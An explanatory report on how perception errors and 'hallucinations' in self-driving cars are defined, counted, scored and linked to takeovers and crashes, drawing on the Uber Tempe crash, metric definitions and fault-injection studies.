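# Hallucinations and perception errors in self-driving cars: how they are counted, logged and compared with takeovers

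## How a self-driving car perceives the road and who watches it

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates for all or part of a trip. The software builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor data, updates it many times a second, and uses it to drive. Sometimes the picture includes an object that does not exist, misses one that does, or gives a real object the wrong position, speed or category. Some people in the industry, though not all of them mean the same thing by it, call such errors hallucinations, a word borrowed from the term for chatbots' false statements.

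People can estimate how often a self-driving car misperceives the road from the data it stores about its own driving, or by counting takeovers, the moments when a human took control from the software. The two methods give very different answers. Understanding why requires knowing how the car forms its picture of the road and who, if anyone, can notice when that picture is wrong.

### From sensor to brake

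*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides self-driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception works out where the car is and what is happening around it. Detection finds objects in the sensor data and labels them, for example as cars, pedestrians or cyclists. Tracking links each object to the same object a moment earlier, which gives it a history, and prediction extends that history a few seconds into the future. The result is usually a list of objects, the core of what Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) call the world model in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The planner chooses a path around the listed objects, and the control stage turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the simplest version of this design, the planner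 receives no other information about what is on the road, so its plan does not account for a person missing from the list.

Most robotaxi companies build the list using data from three kinds of sensor. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections to produce a precise three-dimensional outline of nearby objects. Radar does much the same with radio waves, but it also measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Cameras capture colour and writing, such as those on traffic lights and street signs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives these different strengths as the reason Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, uses all three. Tesla uses only cameras.

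More sensors also mean more conflicting readings for the software to resolve. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus that its lidar had detected correctly. Cruise said the model had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected the lidar data, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator.

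### One pedestrian, followed for 5.6 seconds

The most detailed public account of how such a system processed sensor data about a person comes from a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The software is long out of date, but its stages ran in the order that textbooks still describe.

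The SUV carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and was travelling at about 44 mph. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, the system created a new object from the lidar data and labelled it "other", meaning unknown. At 4.2 seconds, the label changed back to "vehicle". It switched between the two several times over the next second and a half, then changed to "bicycle", to "other" and, 1.2 seconds before impact, back to "bicycle". The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

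Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's category, and prediction started again from nothing. If it had kept that history, a wrong label might not have mattered much. The software also assigned each object a likely goal based on its category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" as stationary. So from 5.2 to 1.2 seconds before impact, the system predicted that the woman would either stay where she was or travel along the lane next to the SUV's, when she was actually walking across both lanes.

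The planner therefore had nothing to avoid. Only 1.5 seconds before impact, with the object partly in the SUV's lane, did it plan a path around her to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that path was no longer possible. The situation now counted as an emergency, and Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in emergencies while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms, in which the car would manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that did not exist. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. When the delay ended, the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began only a gentle slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

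At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 74 metres (243 feet) from the pedestrian. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. The sensors had detected her early enough, but the system lost time between detecting her and predicting her path. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip because every component was running as Uber had designed it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake to soften a crash it cannot avoid.

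### When there is no list to check

The NTSB could find the faulty step because Uber's software recorded the object's category and predicted path while it was running. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, reports that advocates of separate modules cite this kind of traceability as an advantage. It also gives the standard complaint that errors accumulate from one module to the next because each passes on only a few descriptors, such as position and speed. The Tempe crash illustrates this problem too.

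An end-to-end system replaces the stages with a single neural network, trained to turn sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the common training method: the network learns to imitate recorded human driving, and further training then rewards it for handling rare and dangerous situations well. According to the paper, Tesla moved to such a network in 2024, with version 12 of the system it sells as Full Self-Driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach. In switching, Tesla gave up modules, which it had once preferred because they were "so much easier to debug", according to its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

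Perception errors are hard to count in an end-to-end system because, as Stratil and colleagues write, "explicit perception outputs are lost". If the car brakes on an empty road, the log may have no entry such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" that someone could compare with the video and mark as false.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end methods that leave out perception and prediction as separate steps from those that learn object detection as an additional task alongside driving. The resulting list of detected objects helps, but the steering command need not depend on it. The car could brake for something else in the image even when the list is correct, or drive well when the list is wrong. Waymo trains its model end to end but also has it output objects and road elements, which the company says it uses for safety checks while the car is driving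 (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). A separate layer of software then checks each proposed path.

Waymo also has an interest in this argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest record. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Neither the interview nor Waymo's blog post gives figures for that comparison.

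### Who is watching

Discussions of driving automation usually start from the six levels, numbered 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). For counting errors, the only part of the scale that matters is who is responsible for watching the road. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver throughout and has to monitor the road, however much the car does. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to cope without a human driver. SAE, an association of engineers, assigns these roles according to the design of the system, so a driver who stops paying attention still counts as the driver. The level therefore doesn't show whether anyone is actually watching.

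In a driver-assistance car, the owner monitors the system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives the whole route to a chosen destination while the person at the wheel monitors it continuously, ready to intervene at once. These drivers are ordinary customers, and what they notice depends on how closely they are watching.

A test vehicle may have a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules, calls for this person to supervise both the road and the system and to be able to take control at any time. Uber's operator in Tempe had similar instructions. She was supposed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to report unusual events on a tablet, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, Uber expected operators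 to step in only when a collision was imminent, and not over a system error or a misclassified object. Even an attentive operator following that rule would have let most of the system's mistakes pass without intervening, and so would have recorded less.

Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin put the safety person in the passenger seat at first, which fits none of the usual descriptions neatly.

Driverless cars have remote assistants, whom California's rules define as people outside the vehicle who give it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The rules treat remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, as a separate category. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving software, which can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty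 at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. How often remote assistants help is unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all of them declined to say. Tesla did disclose that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

Remote assistance catches situations that the software flags as difficult. It is poorly suited to catching missed objects, because a pedestrian the software never detected does not itself trigger a request for help. Remote assistants can also be wrong. The senator's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

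Sometimes a self-driving car has nobody inside who could take over. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger struck a nine-year-old crossing the street near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is right, the car hit her even though its perception worked.

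### Takeover, exposure, reference truth

A takeover happens when a human takes control from the driving system, whether or not the system issued a request. The operator of Uber's SUV could take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and the system could sound an alert to request a takeover. Advice from a remote assistant does not count because the software keeps driving, but Tesla's remote driving would count because it puts a human in control. Regulators have used a related term, "disengagement", which has its own legal definitions.

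A count of takeovers or errors means little without the exposure, the amount of driving during which they could have occurred. Companies tend to report exposure in miles, and Waymo's cars cover more than four million a week. It can also be measured in hours or in encounters with a particular kind of road user, and the choice can change the result considerably. On the stretch of road in Tempe where the woman died, the city counted 66 pedestrians and about 16,800 northbound vehicles in a day. A system that handled pedestrians badly could drive there for a long time and still show a low error rate per mile, because it met so few of them.

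Identifying a perception error requires knowing what was really there. Hoss and colleagues distinguish ground truth, a perfect description of the scene, from a reference, an approximation produced by a better perception system than the one being tested. Only a reference is ever available, and this report uses "reference truth" to mean the best one available. People usually make it by labelling the car's own recordings, with the help of software that can use later frames to identify what was unclear in earlier ones. This method needs little equipment, but the reference has the same blind spots as the car's sensors. If a parked van hid a child from the car, the child is unlikely to appear in the reference either.

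The undisputed reference truth in Tempe is that a woman with a bicycle was crossing from left to right. The data show that the car changed her category more than half a dozen times and made wrong predictions for several seconds. The same trip had one recorded takeover, 0.02 seconds before impact.

If the pedestrian had walked a little more slowly and the SUV had passed in front of her, the car's data would have contained the same errors. The operator would probably have kept looking at her phone, the system would again have reported no failure, and the takeover count would have been zero. Uber reviewed segments of its recorded video, so someone might have found the episode by luck. A takeover is recorded because a human acted, but a perception error may leave a trace only in the car's internal data, which can be hard to interpret in an end-to-end system that produces no list of objects.

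## What counts as a hallucination or perception error

Anyone searching a car's data for errors must first define an error. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified the woman its car hit as a pedestrian. If a hallucination means perceiving something that does not exist, there were none, because she was there. The same failure counts as one long hallucination, or more than half a dozen short ones, if the term covers any incorrect perception of the road.

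### Seeing what is not there

Missy Cummings, the engineer and former US safety adviser, told the podcast The Deep View that all computer vision systems hallucinate, and that this is the same problem generative AI has. Her main example was the rotating lights on police cars and fire engines, which have caused trouble for cars from Tesla, Waymo and Cruise. That trouble could be a ghost object (something the system reports that does not exist) or a failure to detect a fire engine. She wants cars to detect the situations in which they are likely to go wrong and, near a fire engine, to pull over until it has gone.

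*Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for cases where a car detects something that isn't there. The article, from the trucking magazine Land Line, covers Cummings's study of more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars. According to Land Line, about half the crashes involved a hallucination of this kind, and only 10% involved a car failing to detect a real object.

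The article also says that nearly half the crashes were rear-end collisions, which it links to phantom braking, so these may well be the same crashes as the half attributed to ghost objects. If so, someone probably inferred the ghost objects from the braking rather than finding them in the cars' data.

*Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) defines phantom braking as sudden and unexpected deceleration. This definition describes what the car does and leaves the cause open, which seems right, since Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the cause was still a mystery. In the same article, she described a Cruise robotaxi that braked hard and stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because its software predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn. The oncoming car kept going straight and hit it. The software's only error was its prediction of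 what a real car would do. Braking for which the road scene gives no reason is therefore only a clue that the system may have reported a ghost object.

### Six types and one definition

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit definition. Drawing on psychology, it defines a hallucination as a failure of machine perception that appears as a perceptual experience "without corresponding external stimuli" but with the same force and clarity as a genuine one. The researchers built software that inserts six types of hallucination into the object data of a simulated car as it tries to cross a street with traffic.

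| Type | What the software does | Perception without a stimulus? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost object ("phantom perception") | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | Yes |
| Missed object | Deletes a real vehicle | No, a stimulus without a perception |
| Blind region | Deletes every vehicle in a strip 40°, 50° or 60° wide | No, as for a missed object |
| Linear drift | Multiplies vehicles' distances from the intersection by a random factor between 0 and 2 | Arguable: real vehicle, wrong place |
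| Angular drift | Rotates vehicles' positions by 5° to 25° | Arguable: real vehicle, wrong place |
| Latency | Delivers the data about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | Arguable: real vehicle, old position |

Only the ghost object clearly fits the definition. A missed object is the reverse, a stimulus without a perception. A car that misses a truck can't be said to perceive an empty lane without a stimulus, because a list of detected objects has no entries for empty road. Hoss (2023) makes this point about object lists in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* when he explains why nobody can count correctly reported absences.

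Drift and latency are harder to classify. The simulated traffic reaches 54 km/h, or 15 metres a second, so a delay of 0.58 seconds can leave a vehicle's reported position almost 9 metres behind the real one. The system then reports a vehicle in an empty spot and nothing at the vehicle's real position. A tester may count this as one late detection or as a ghost plus a miss, depending on how closely the two positions have to match.

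Psychologists call the distorted perception of a real thing an illusion rather than a hallucination, and that word would suit these cases better. It would also suit the paper's own example, in which a car's software got the size and position of a real insect wrong. The insect had landed on the rear camera, and the software, which stitches the camera images together, showed a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

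The paper's abstract defines hallucinations more loosely, as false perceptions that corrupt the car's awareness of its situation, and all six types fit that definition. The list is a good one for perception errors, but the psychological definition is too narrow for it. The paper also sorts the six types by what they distort, which is more useful than calling them all hallucinations. Ghosts, misses and blind regions distort recognition, the two drifts distort position, and latency distorts timing. A single hallucination rate would hide an important difference between types, since missed objects raised the odds of a collision far more than ghosts did in the paper's simulations.

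Perception error is the broader and safer term. It covers any safety-relevant difference between the scene the driving system reports and the actual scene. A hallucination, in the narrow sense, is a perception error in which the system detects an object or event that doesn't exist. Testers call a hallucinated object a false positive and a missed object a false negative. Perception errors also include wrong positions, speeds, categories and times for real objects the system has detected.

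### What the chatbot comparison gets wrong

Comparing a self-driving car's errors to a chatbot's hallucinations is reasonable. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings argues that both systems use statistics to guess what should come next, a word for the chatbot and a steering input for the car, and that neither understands the situation. A car may brake for a shadow just as a chatbot may produce a false sentence.

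Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn’t Magic and Shouldn’t Be Treated as Such*, written for the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, is more careful and calls the networks used in driving "similar (but not identical)" to language models. The word "hallucination", as used for chatbots, is also a poor fit for the failure he describes at most length. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and dragged her. The robotaxi had been tracking her moments before. Abuelsamid writes that its software seemed to lose track of her once the other car hid her from view. When she reappeared, it did not connect her with the person it had just tracked and could not classify her in time. An engineer who counted only invented objects as hallucinations would miss this case, because the software lost track of a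 real person.

A detector's errors are also easier to count than a chatbot's. Each of its reports concerns a particular place at a particular moment, so a person with a good enough recording can usually mark it right or wrong. The detector also gives each object a confidence score, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the system passes the object to the planner. If they raise that threshold, the car reports fewer nonexistent objects but misses more real ones. Berge and colleagues analyze phantom braking with signal detection theory, which was developed for such trade-offs between false alarms and missed signals.

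Cummings is probably right that no vision system will ever be free of hallucinations, and the same holds for missed objects. But neither point shows how often a given car makes either error.

### How a detection is scored

To score a detector, a tester matches the objects the system reported at a given instant with the objects in the reference truth for that instant. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a match. A matched reported object is a true positive, an unmatched reported object is a false positive, and an unmatched reference object is a false negative.

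One common method measures the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union, runs from 0 to 1, and testers often require at least 0.5. The other common method measures the distance between the boxes' centres and accepts a pair within, say, 2 metres. KITTI, a widely used public test set, scores by overlap. The tracking test in nuScenes, a set of 1,000 urban driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, uses centre distance.

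Either method can produce odd results. Hoss gives the example of a system that detects only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 16 metres long and the system reports a box covering the last 4 metres, the centres are 6 metres apart and the overlap is 0.25, so the box doesn't match the truck under either method. The tester records one ghost and one miss, even though the system correctly located the part of the truck that a car driving behind it needs to avoid.

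With small objects, even a slight position error can make a detection fail the overlap test. If the system places a pedestrian 25 centimetres to one side, and both boxes are half a metre square, the overlap is only 0.33 and the detection fails. Under the 2-metre rule it passes, but so does one that places a person standing on the kerb 1.9 metres into the lane.

The tester also has to decide whether the categories in a pair must match. If they must, every frame from Tempe in which the software classified the woman as a vehicle contains two errors, a false vehicle and a missed pedestrian. If matching positions are enough, the same frames contain no error.

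Testers also need a rule for objects hidden from the car. They may excuse the system for not reporting a pedestrian behind a truck, or they may expect it to keep track of her if it detected her a moment earlier. Under the more lenient rule, the Cruise software would have passed during the seconds when it lost track of the woman.

Two standard ratios summarise the result:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

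recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision falls when the system reports objects that aren't there, and recall falls when it misses real objects. Both depend on the confidence threshold. In a frame with 20 real objects, a network with a low threshold might report 24 objects, 19 of them real, for a precision of 79% and a recall of 95%. With a high threshold, the same network might report 16 objects there, all real, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%.

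Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by publishing average precision, which combines the results over the whole range of thresholds, and the mean of that figure over all object categories (mAP). This is a reasonable way to compare two networks, but it does not measure how many ghost objects a car reports on the road, where it uses a single threshold.

Ghosts also lack a natural denominator. A medical test's false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. A driving system has no equivalent group, because nobody can count the nonexistent objects it correctly did not report. A ghost rate therefore has to be per reported object, per frame, per hour or per mile.

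### Position and speed

Standard scores treat all objects of a category alike. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) notes that a detector that always reports a nonexistent object directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports a nonexistent object 30 metres behind it. The first car might never set off, while the second would probably drive normally. According to *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the more elaborate nuScenes detection score also does not account for how far an object is from the car.

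Counting only ghosts and misses also overlooks errors in how the system measures the real objects it detects. Hoss notes that a correct detection can be unsafe if its estimated speed is wrong, and that a missed object can be harmless if it is far enough away. If the system locates a moving cyclist perfectly but estimates her speed as zero, a rule that checks only position counts a true positive, even though the car may pull out in front of her.

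One remedy is to run the car's planner once with the reference objects and once with the objects the system detected, then compare the two plans. An error that doesn't change the plan adds no penalty. The 2020 planner-centric paper tested such a score by deleting five vehicles from each scene. The penalty was larger when the deleted vehicles were close to the car or moving fast, even though the number of misses stayed roughly constant.

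Another approach defines in advance where a collision is possible. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules Mobileye published in 2017, and penalises missed objects inside the zones those rules define. The resulting safety score can rank results differently from mAP. Among four sets of results in the paper, the one with the highest mAP, 0.37, has a safety score of 0.47, while another with an mAP of 0.22 scores 0.58. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a rival metric, argues that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules do not give the best results in safety-critical situations.

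Plain counts are worth keeping alongside these scores. Hoss cites work by Schreier and colleagues in which metrics that ignore the planner predicted driving performance best. A planner-based score also depends on the planner. A ghost ahead doesn't worsen the score if the car was going to stop there anyway, and two companies with different planners can get different scores from identical perception.

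Fixed zones also carry a risk, because a tester who excludes everyone more than 20 metres from the road might exclude someone running towards the intersection.

### When the driving model also writes

Some newer driving models take in camera images and produce text as well as a path for the car. The text may describe the scene or explain a manoeuvre, and it can mention things that are not there. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such false details hallucinations, which is close to the word's meaning for chatbots. *VLMine* (2024) reports a typical example. Given a camera image of a busy street from Waymo's public data, a vision-language model described cars, a bus and bicycles, but also a nonexistent dog crossing with the pedestrians. The model tended to add dogs to descriptions of busy city streets.

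*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) proposes testing vision-language models for these errors before they are used in cars. It treats the models as black boxes, shows them nuScenes images and compares the objects they name with the reference. The models tested are general-purpose, and include OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA. In a car, they would monitor perception rather than drive.

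For each image, the hallucination ratio is the number of invented objects divided by the number of distinct objects that are in the image, in the model's answer, or both. If an image contains 8 real objects and the model names 6 of them plus a dog that isn't there, the ratio is 1 in 9, or about 11%. If the image contains 28 real objects and the model gives the same answer, the ratio falls to 1 in 29, or about 3%, even though the model has still invented one dog. An average over images therefore depends partly on how crowded the streets were.

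The 2025 low-rank method tries to filter out such errors. Several models each write a caption, and the software turns the captions into numerical vectors, works out what they have in common and keeps the caption that deviates least. On nuScenes images, this picked a hallucination-free caption 87% of the time. That figure measures the filter's success and gives little indication of how often any one model hallucinates. Because the filter relies on agreement, it would also be weak against errors that most of the models share. If most of them described a dog that wasn't there, the filter would probably reject a correct caption that left it out.

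*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber AV Labs, is the fullest test of models that actually drive. It ran three models with public weights (ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5) in the CARLA simulator. Each of the main scenarios contained exactly one critical object: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models checked every text the driving models wrote against the object's true type and position, and decided by majority vote whether the text named anything absent from the scene. Human checkers agreed with these decisions almost perfectly on 200 samples.

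For the pedestrian scenarios, the paper's main text gives hallucination rates of 60–72% for ORION and 3–21% for the Alpamayo models. ORION's rate excludes a phantom car that it describes because of a known fault. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models.

If anything, the comparison favors ORION, because its developers trained it on data from CARLA, while the Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads and tested in an unfamiliar environment.

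Whether these false texts count as perception errors depends on whether they affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's text with their own and leaving everything else the same. In ORION, a text that had made the car slow down shortened the predicted path over the next 3 seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text influences ORION's driving, but apparently not through its meaning, so a false statement about a pedestrian reveals little about what the car will do.

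With Alpamayo v1.5, by contrast, when the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian while the car drove along an empty street, it had travelled 15 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. With text about a car, it had travelled 20 metres less. The model's own text had a similar effect. On an empty suburban route, it mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there, and the car got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. With text telling it to accelerate, the car finished every time.

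The paper acknowledges that the unfamiliar simulator probably makes these effects look larger than they are. Still, for safety purposes, an invented animal in Alpamayo's text is a ghost object, while the same words from ORION may be only a bad explanation. A hallucination rate based on the text alone would count both the same way.

### One hour, counted several ways

Suppose a car drives for an hour and updates its list of objects 10 times a second, which gives 36,000 frames. If each frame contains 20 real objects, there are 720,000 object instances. The system makes two errors in the hour. It reports a ghost for 2 seconds and misses a pedestrian for 1.5 seconds.

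| Measure | Ghost object | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Frames affected | 20 of 36,000 (0.056%) | 15 of 36,000 (0.042%) |
| Object instances missed | none | 15 of 720,000 (0.002%) |
| Events per hour | 1 | 1 |

Precision and recall for the hour are both above 99.99%. A company could truthfully publish that figure, or say that its system misses 0.002% of objects, or that the system makes a perception error every half hour. All three statements describe the same drive, but the last sounds far worse. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 20 metres while the pedestrian is missing from its list.

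The unit therefore has to be chosen before errors are counted. The percentage of object instances missed shrinks as the scene gets more crowded. With 40 objects in each frame, mostly parked cars, the missed pedestrian falls to 0.001% of instances, although she is in no less danger. Events are closer to what people care about, but they need a minimum duration. If the same hour also contained 40 ghosts that each lasted a single frame, the event count would be 42 with no minimum and 2 with a minimum of half a second. Leaving out the single-frame ghosts is reasonable if the planner ignores them, but misleading if the car reacts to each one. The counting rule must also specify whether it is one event or two when the system loses a pedestrian, detects her again for one frame and then loses her again.

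The error count depends just as much on the confidence score above which the system reports an object and the overlap or distance at which a tester accepts a match. The confidence threshold should be the one the car drives with. The count also depends on the relevance rule, which determines which objects are included. If the pedestrian was on the far pavement walking away, a tester who counts only objects that could enter the car's path would leave her out, and the hour would contain at most one error.

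The last step is to divide the number of errors by exposure, such as the distance driven or the number of pedestrians the car met. Two errors in the hour work out to 6.7 per 100 kilometres if the car covered 30 kilometres of city streets, or 2 per 100 kilometres if it covered 100 kilometres of motorway. If the car met only ten pedestrians, it lost sight of one in ten of them.

Readers can interpret a published rate only if it comes with its unit, thresholds, minimum duration, relevance rule and exposure. For the city version of this hour, the report could give two events, one ghost and one missed pedestrian, in one hour and 30 kilometres. It would also state that the count includes only errors that lasted at least half a second in or near the car's path, at the confidence threshold used on the road and with matches accepted within 2 metres.

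## How a perception error becomes a braking event or a crash

A wrong detection has to get through tracking, prediction and planning before the car does anything wrong, and most don't. If the car detects a nonexistent object on the far pavement for two seconds, probably nothing changes. The same error in the car's own lane can make it brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong plan

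Tracking removes the briefest errors. A typical tracker adds an object to the list only after the detector has reported it several times in a row. With ten updates a second and a rule of three detections, a ghost that lasts one or two frames never reaches the planner. A two-second ghost reaches it after about 0.3 seconds and stays on the list for the remaining 1.7 seconds. It may stay longer, because trackers usually keep an object for a few frames after the detector stops reporting it, so that they don't drop real objects the detector briefly misses. The three-detection rule also delays every real object by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

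The software then predicts where the object will go. A ghost parked beside the road affects the car's driving only if the software predicts that it will move into the car's path. A real cyclist can also cause needless braking if the software wrongly predicts that she will swerve.

If the predicted paths cross, the planner has to slow the car or steer around the object. To stop before reaching it, the car needs a constant deceleration of v² ÷ 2d, where v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the object. At 50 km/h, a stationary ghost 60 metres ahead requires 1.6 m/s², a gentle slowdown. At 20 metres it requires 4.8 m/s², which is hard braking. If the ghost vanishes after 1.7 seconds, the car has slowed to about 40 km/h in the first case and about 21 km/h in the second, with no obstacle visible to other drivers.

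Whether the braking leads to a crash depends mostly on the driver behind. *Conquering Ghosts* (Jin, Han and Wang, 2022) describes being hit from behind after an emergency stop as the main danger of a ghost vehicle. In the 20-metre case, a driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² avoids the self-driving car with about 3 metres to spare. A driver half a second behind, with the same reaction time and braking, hits it, so the same perception error produces a crash report only in the second case.

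A missed object has the opposite effect, leaving the plan unchanged when it should change. The pedestrian was missing from the list for 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. If the gap begins when she is 50 metres ahead, she is back on the list at 29 metres, and the car can stop before reaching her by braking at 3.3 m/s². If it begins at 31 metres, she is back on the list at 10 metres, and the car hits her at about 26 km/h even if it instantly brakes at 7 m/s².

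### Fewer misses, more ghosts

Lowering the confidence threshold puts that pedestrian on the list sooner, along with more shadows and reflections. How low the threshold should go depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an object is real, braking is worthwhile when

p > cost of needless braking ÷ (cost of needless braking + cost of hitting the object)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake for anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. If it brakes for a hundred objects that each have a 1% chance, it will on average make 99 needless stops and one useful one. Those 99 stops are still less bad in total than one collision, but few passengers would put up with such a car, and each stop risks a rear-end collision. Designers can instead let the car slow gently for a doubtful object while it collects more data. Uber handled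 the same problem more crudely in Tempe, by delaying braking for one second.

Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Through Ghosts*, consider a perception system tuned to miss almost nothing, because a planner can hardly recover from an object it never receives. Such a system also reports ghosts, which are objects that aren't there. To test how ghosts affect driving, the researchers trained a driving network on perfect object data in the CARLA simulator, then added ghosts near the car, each typically lasting two or three frames. The car hit nothing, but its average speed fell by about a quarter and its acceleration became rougher.

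A threshold that discarded low-confidence objects restored most of the lost speed. The collision rate rose from 0% to 5%, but the researchers warn that the collision figures have little statistical significance. The experiment therefore shows that ghost objects slow a car down, but not whether the threshold made it less safe. The threshold also worked less well when the researchers shifted the confidence scores away from the values they had assumed, which can easily happen on real roads.

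Their remedy was to drop the threshold and give the planner the confidence scores. A network trained on that input regained full speed, with the same 5% collision rate. Jin and colleagues object that the scores don't help when a perception system assigns high confidence to an error. They check detections against the surrounding traffic instead. Drivers react to real vehicles, so if other cars drive through a detected car, it probably isn't there. This approach looks useful on busy roads, but an empty motorway has no other vehicles to compare against, so the planner must again rely on the detector.

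### Injecting errors at a simulated crossing

Nascimento and colleagues measured how much different errors raise the risk of a collision. Their simulated car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and must cross a one-way street on which five vehicles have priority. The planner predicts when the junction will be clear, picks the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car gets across, hits something or stops for good because it finds no safe gap.

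The researchers compared 8,695 runs without injected errors with 9,661 runs that used one of the six error types. They set the probability of an error at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In half the conditions, the software made a new random draw every control cycle, about every 15 milliseconds, so errors flickered on and off. In the other half, it drew once at the start, and any error lasted the whole run.

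Without injection, roughly 1 crossing in 100 ended in a collision. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision (the number of runs with one divided by the number without) by 3.09. For events this rare, the odds are close to the probability.

| Type of error | Collision odds compared with no injection | Change in average closest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 5.20 times | −1.42 m |
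| Blind region | 4.92 times | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 times | −1.72 m |
| Ghost object | 2.23 times | −1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 times | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 times (not significant) | −1.52 m |

The difference between missed objects and ghosts looks reliable, since their 95% confidence intervals (3.91–6.88 and 1.53–3.17) do not overlap. Much of the remaining ranking reflects the layout of this junction. Traffic came from the left, and rotating the vehicles' positions by 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Deleting or inventing the first vehicle in the queue raised the odds about sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them to a quarter of the baseline. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

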